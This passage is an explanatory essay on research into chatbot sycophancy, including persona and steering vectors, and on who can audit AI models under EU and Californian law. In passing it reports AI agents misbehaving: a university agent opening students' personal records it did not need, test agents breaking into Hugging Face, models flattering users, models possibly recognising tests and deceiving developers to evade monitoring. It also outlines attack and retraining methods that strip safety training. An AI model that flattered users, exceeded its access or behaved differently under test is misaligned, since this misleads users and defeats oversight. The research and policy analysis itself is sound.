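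The team also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeing chatbot, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. With preferences like these, an A/B test that measures what users like will tend to favour a sycophantic update.

### Looking for the cause in training and use

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen the chatbot's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

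Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since tested similar explanations without examining any activations (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. They first examined three datasets, of the kind developers use for training, in which people chose between two answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the others were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

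People's preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which weakens the common explanation that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. But training can amplify a small preference in the data into a large effect on the model.

The Meta team also trained a small Llama model, using another language model to score its answers. The scoring rules either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that scoring rules can cause sycophancy but does not show how often they do.

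The largest effect came from information about the user. Across 14 models, putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The users were invented, but the result supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. The charity could test whether its chatbot gives franker advice without a profile of the tenant, which wouldn't require understanding the model's internals.

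### Persona vectors

Interpretability researchers have looked inside models for what distinguishes sycophantic answers from others. The best-known method comes from *Persona vectors*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in July 2025, three months after OpenAI withdrew its update.

The method begins with a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automated process uses the description to get contrasting answers from a model, some sycophantic and some not, and filters out those that don't fit. Researchers record the activations for both groups and subtract the averages:

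v = average h for sycophantic answers − average h for other answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes several uses for the resulting vector, v. Researchers can monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations lie in the direction of v. They can also steer against the trait by subtracting v while the model writes its answer. Chen and colleagues found that when further training moved a model's activations along the vector, the model's behaviour tended to become more sycophantic. A developer who had thought to look for sycophancy could therefore use the vector to check each new version during training.

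Steering against a trait after training also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. An alternative called preventative steering did less damage. In this method, researchers add the sycophancy vector while the model trains on sycophantic examples. If fitting those examples requires a shift of 5 along the vector and researchers supply 4, training needs to build only 1 into the parameters, and only that 1 remains when they stop adding the vector. Real training may not follow this arithmetic exactly.

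Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested a version of this on three Qwen3.5 models, using a feature from a sparse autoencoder as the vector. The method left the largest model 62 per cent less sycophantic than ordinary training on the same examples did. It limited how much sycophancy the model learned, but didn't necessarily make the model less sycophantic than it was before training. Applying the vector more strongly could damage the model's writing. At those strengths, random vectors sometimes reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did, so the benefit might have come from general disruption.

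Wang and colleagues had hoped that a less sycophantic model would also refuse harmful requests more often. At the dose that cut sycophancy by 62 per cent, refusals rose by only 2 per cent relative to ordinary training, and in the smallest model they fell.

### Steering against too much agreement

A model that agrees less may also stop agreeing with true statements. Buchan (2026) checked for this in Llama-3-8B by presenting both sides of each topic (*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*). If a model agrees with one user that cats are better than dogs, and just as readily with another that dogs are better than cats, it is probably deferring to the user. If it agrees with only one side, it may have a consistent preference.

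Buchan made a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations when it agreed and when it disagreed. Steering reduced agreement by 89 per cent on topics where the model had been endorsing both sides. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14 per cent. The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the vector affected both. For the charity, this could mean a chatbot that stops flattering tenants but sometimes tells those with a valid claim that they don't have one.

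*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results with vectors for general roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge". On average, the critical roles reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in one model and 98 per cent as much in another. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, the second model still gave correct answers about all 16 factual claims in a test. Only eight of those claims were true, so the test could miss a tendency to reject true statements. If steering made the model reject 14 per cent of them, it would still accept all eight about three times in ten (0.86⁸ ≈ 0.30). In the second model, random vectors also reduced sycophancy somewhat, and some vectors at high strength made it repeat the same phrase endlessly.

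Researchers may also think they have found a sycophancy vector when there isn't one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied models that switched from correct trivia answers to wrong ones in about 42 per cent of cases when a user objected. In an early sample, a direction in one model's activations seemed to predict when the model would give in. The direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for that model and 0.55 for the other.

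These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also looked for a single direction at one point in the processing, so the signal may be elsewhere. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares several parts of a model, and according to Aamir and Bin Adil, steering worked only on a small set of attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step.

Behavioural results may not transfer between models. Aamir and Bin Adil found that one model gave in more often to "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, while the other gave in more often to the emotional appeal.

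### The trial nobody has run

The two approaches have mostly answered different questions about sycophancy.

| | Studies of people and behaviour | Studies of internals |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the GPT-4o problem? | Some expert testers sensed it before release, and public use exposed it within three days | No reported role |
| Who measured harm to people? | Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Nobody |
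| What causes did they suggest? | User feedback, scoring rules and user profiles | Activation patterns linked to agreement |
| What remedies did they offer? | Restoring the old model, new instructions and new tests | Steering after or during training |
| Has anyone shown that the remedy reduces harm to people? | No | No |

No published study has used an internal method to make a chatbot less sycophantic and then measured whether its users were better off. Separate studies have found that agreement affects people's judgement and that steering reduces agreement, but they examined different behaviours. Kelkar and colleagues measured whether a model chose the same answer as the user to multiple-choice questions about philosophy, while Cheng and colleagues studied people hearing that they had behaved well in a quarrel. A steering vector that reduces the first kind of agreement might leave the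 second unchanged.

The closest study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), shows that such a trial is feasible. The researchers used steering to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Steering let the researchers vary the trait in precise steps, and participants couldn't easily override it by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

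The warmer versions made people sadder to end their conversations than the colder ones did, by 6 points out of 100, and more likely to want AI companionship in future. A moderately warm version had the largest effects, so reducing a trait slightly from its maximum could make matters worse. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health, so a large change in a model's behaviour can leave the most important outcomes unchanged, at least over that period.

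A trial for sycophancy could use the same design and measure willingness to repair a conflict as one of its outcomes. It should also include a group whose chatbot is only instructed to be frank, because OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o problem was to change the model's instructions. If that group did just as well, a company would have little reason to steer the model's activations. The researchers would also need to let people switch to another chatbot, since many prefer one that agrees with them.

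## Who can get the evidence, and what does the law require?

Kirk and colleagues could steer a chatbot and measure its effects on people because Meta had published the parameters of the Llama model they used. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same trial on ChatGPT, because its parameters are secret. Outsiders also can't search ChatGPT's logs to learn whether people return more often after it flatters them. Studies of internal mechanisms need parameters and activations, and many studies of societal interaction need records of use. The same few companies hold both kinds of evidence for the most popular chatbots.

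Publishing a model's parameters lets researchers examine its internal mechanisms, but when people run the model on their own computers, its developer receives no record of the conversations. The models that researchers can examine most fully are therefore often the ones whose use is hardest to observe. The housing charity, by contrast, has records of 4,000 conversations a month, which it could share with a researcher if the tenants agreed. But if its chatbot runs on a closed model, the charity cannot provide the model's activations.

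### Who can see what

Access varies from one company and contract to another, but for a closed model it usually looks like this:

| | Records of use | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Conversations, within the company's privacy rules | Parameters and activations, for staff with permission |
| Evaluators under contract | Whatever the company agrees to share | Usually its answers, sometimes more |
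| Government institutes | What companies report or share | Often its answers before release, sometimes more |
| Academics | Published statistics and volunteers' conversations | Its answers |
| The public | Their own conversations and published statistics | Its answers |

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026), professional AI auditor Anna August describes reviewing a university's AI agent. The agent answered general questions about things like the academic calendar, but it had started opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. The university's engineers had seen this in the access logs and fixed it, but no rule required them to record it, and outsiders would never have known if the university hadn't volunteered for an audit. August says outsiders generally depend on the goodwill of a system's builders to learn about such failures. OpenAI's teams had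 seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside learned that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that hires its own auditor can also negotiate what the auditor sees. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent.

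Governments could do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories. But the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom favours a competitive market of independent verifiers instead.

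### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues reviewed outside audits of leading closed models in January 2024 and knew of none that had used more than black-box access and a few documents. They argue that a rigorous audit requires more than this, and only part of their argument depends on interpretability.

To find out how badly a model can behave, an auditor has to search for inputs that make it fail. Access to the model's parameters, called white-box access, lets the auditor guide this search with gradients, which measure how much small changes to the input would raise the chance of a harmful answer. Without the parameters, the auditor mostly has to rely on trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box access to open models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones. White-box access is therefore useful,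 but auditors who lack it for a closed model can still get some of the benefit by working with open models.

White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training by training it on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can do the same to find out which dangerous abilities a thief, or a customer allowed to retrain the model, could bring back.

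A black-box auditor can't test the parts of a product separately either. If the tenants' chatbot refuses to help someone forge a tenancy agreement, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The charity would need to know which before it changed the filter.

Casper and colleagues' argument from interpretability is less convincing than their arguments from attacks and retraining, which don't require the auditor to understand the model's internals. They imagine an auditor who worries that a model will pander to users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed answers. This is right in principle, but a classifier can also fail because researchers looked in the wrong place. Casper and colleagues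 accept that such methods are imperfect.

They also want auditors to see documents, training data and the company's test results, so that auditors can check what the company hasn't. In Anthropic's exercise with the invented Oxford study, a plain search of the training text often found the answer almost at once.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Auditors can use the same method on any model, and this access exposes fewer secrets. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but there is no such guarantee if a model can recognise tests and behave differently during them. Otherwise, the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the minimum access may still not be enough, and the 2024 paper leaves open when auditors need more.

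Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to state what access they had, which would take almost no effort. Without that statement, a reader who sees "an outside auditor found no serious problems" can't tell whether the auditor spent an afternoon asking the model questions or a month examining its parameters.

### Secrecy, security and privacy

Companies have good reasons to guard their parameters. A rival with a stolen copy could skip the cost of training, and a criminal could strip out the safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. A company can keep the parameters on its own servers and let auditors run analyses through an interface. It can also host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do with the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors. Contracts can require confidentiality, and the law can forbid conflicts of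 interest, as it does for American financial auditors.

An interface can still leak a model's parameters. Suppose it shows that a neuron has a value of 2 and adds 3 to the next step. The auditor can divide 3 by 2 to find that the connecting parameter is 1.5. With enough such reports, someone could rebuild part of the model, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for companies to contest particular requests. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

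In 2021, while lobbying over the EU AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a language model has learned. But the model's parameters do contain what it has learned, so Google's point isn't an argument against white-box access.

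Privacy is a harder objection to answer because it concerns users rather than the company. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement with the company, but a tenant who described her debts to a chatbot hasn't agreed to let the auditor read about them. One proposal for protecting models could also help protect users' privacy. Auditors would write tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the company would run them on the real ones. A researcher could similarly write an analysis using invented conversations and have the company run it on its logs, much as Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups did. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the analysis properly and not hide important results, unless a regulator could repeat some of the work.

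### Who pays for the research

Companies also influence which questions academics ask. In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* (*New York Times*, September 2026), Farrell, Gopnik and Evans argue that the social sciences, which grew out of efforts to understand the Industrial Revolution, are now poorly placed to understand AI. The Trump administration has sharply cut federal funding for social and behavioural research, private money for some AI-related work has risen steeply, and many social scientists have left universities for AI companies.

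*How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are promising enormous sums for research on the transition to an AI economy. The three writers complain that the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Farrell acknowledges that some people at the companies care about the public interest, but suspects that senior staff also want to make an unpopular technology easier to accept.

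A company can report every result honestly and still never ask whether its customers would be better off without the product. Policy research has similar ties to the industry. According to the contributor list in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, one of the writers now works at Anthropic and one of the advisers at OpenAI.

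Researchers who study AI's social effects can get some evidence from sources other than AI companies. For data on jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a payroll company's records, and Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish government registers. Interpretability researchers can study open models, but only the developer can provide a closed model's activations.

### Tests and documents

Laws could reduce this dependence by requiring companies to produce evidence or hand it over. The main laws in Europe and California differ in what they ask for:

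| Kind of evidence | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Evaluations of the most powerful models | Yearly outside audits of the largest platforms | Summaries of risk assessments |
| Documents | Technical documentation | Risk assessments | A public safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Records of use | Logs and monitoring for high-risk systems | Data for approved researchers | None |
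| Incidents | Serious incidents | No general duty | Critical safety incidents |
| Internals | Access for regulators in some cases | Explanations of algorithms on request | None |

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 did not change these dates and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

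California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". As Singer and colleagues explain, companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check those disclosures.

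So far, oversight relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs better ways to evaluate models, but see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

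### Records of use

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs and monitor performance after sale only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or law enforcement. An amendment delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for such uses, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split the amendment from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026.

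If the housing charity were in Ireland, its chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Tenants would have to be told that they were talking to an AI, a duty the amendment didn't postpone. But the Act wouldn't require the charity to find out whether the advice worked.

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

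The law covers chatbots only in part. X is a designated platform and includes the chatbot Grok, so a researcher could make a case for data about Grok's effects there. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in mid-2025, by OpenAI's count. That is above the threshold, but the Commission also has to designate the service as a platform or search engine, and it is unclear whether designating the search feature would cover conversations that involve no search. A chatbot on a charity's website is far too small to qualify. Even where the law applies, it gives researchers data for studying social effects but doesn't give them access to a model's activations.

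### Incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve deaths or injuries. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A company might need interpretability to recognise such an incident, but the law doesn't require the company to look for one.

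The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Starting in December 2027, the usual limit for high-risk systems will be 15 days. August notes that the university's problem would fall outside these rules, because the chatbot wasn't high-risk and nobody came to harm. August wants companies to register leading models before deployment, report incidents by fixed deadlines, and open their testing environments to independent auditors.

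### Does any law require an explanation?

None of these laws requires a developer to explain how a language model's activations produce its answers, but some allow regulators to seek access to the model itself. If a company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to cover activations. A company that refuses risks a fine. For some high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, certification bodies will be able to examine a model's parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed.

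The wording of the Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of a system's internal mechanisms. Regulators can ask the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. A company could answer by describing how it built and tested a system. For a large language model, nobody can yet fully explain the internal mechanisms.

People affected by automated decisions also have rights to an explanation, but these don't require interpretability either. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said the customer should receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might only need to say how different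 personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the system again, which needs only black-box access. Casper and colleagues warn that many explanations of this kind fail to identify the real causes.

Requiring more would be premature, and even Amodei opposed an early requirement to run interpretability scans. A company under such a requirement could submit a plausible explanation that no regulator knew how to check. A power to demand access is more useful, because investigators can use it with whatever tools they have at the time.

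The main proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 also focus on testing and on powers to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The draft would also require incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

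### Rules for the whole chain

Some legal scholars and computer scientists think laws should focus less on the model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that can write children's stories, legal drafts and computer code has no single purpose to test it against, so rules for it tend to rely on things that are easy to measure, such as the computation used in training. Developers can then cause the same harm by other means. The paper compares this to EU rules on crops altered with one genetic technique, which led seed producers to alter genes at random with chemicals or radiation instead.

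They would start from a harm and trace every step that leads to it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, genetic data, a living organism, and ways to grow, test and release it. A model may help with the early steps, but the later ones require materials and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders and license researchers. Regulators should then ask which of these barriers AI is weakening. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support for this approach, because access to models did not clearly improve performance on the core laboratory tasks.

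The chain matters for ordinary harms too. If a tenant misses a deadline, the fault may lie with the model, the firm that adapted it, the charity's instructions or the tenant's own account of her case. Wang, Barocas and colleagues warn that blame may be hard to divide. The law on faulty components depends on a court being able to separate the component from the product, which may be impossible once someone has adapted a model. But the researchers don't excuse the original developers, who are few and keep a lot of control.

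They also accept rules on the technology itself when rules on its use would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. The attack on Hugging Face is a good candidate for such a rule. OpenAI's agents broke in while OpenAI was testing them, before there was any customer whose use a law could regulate.
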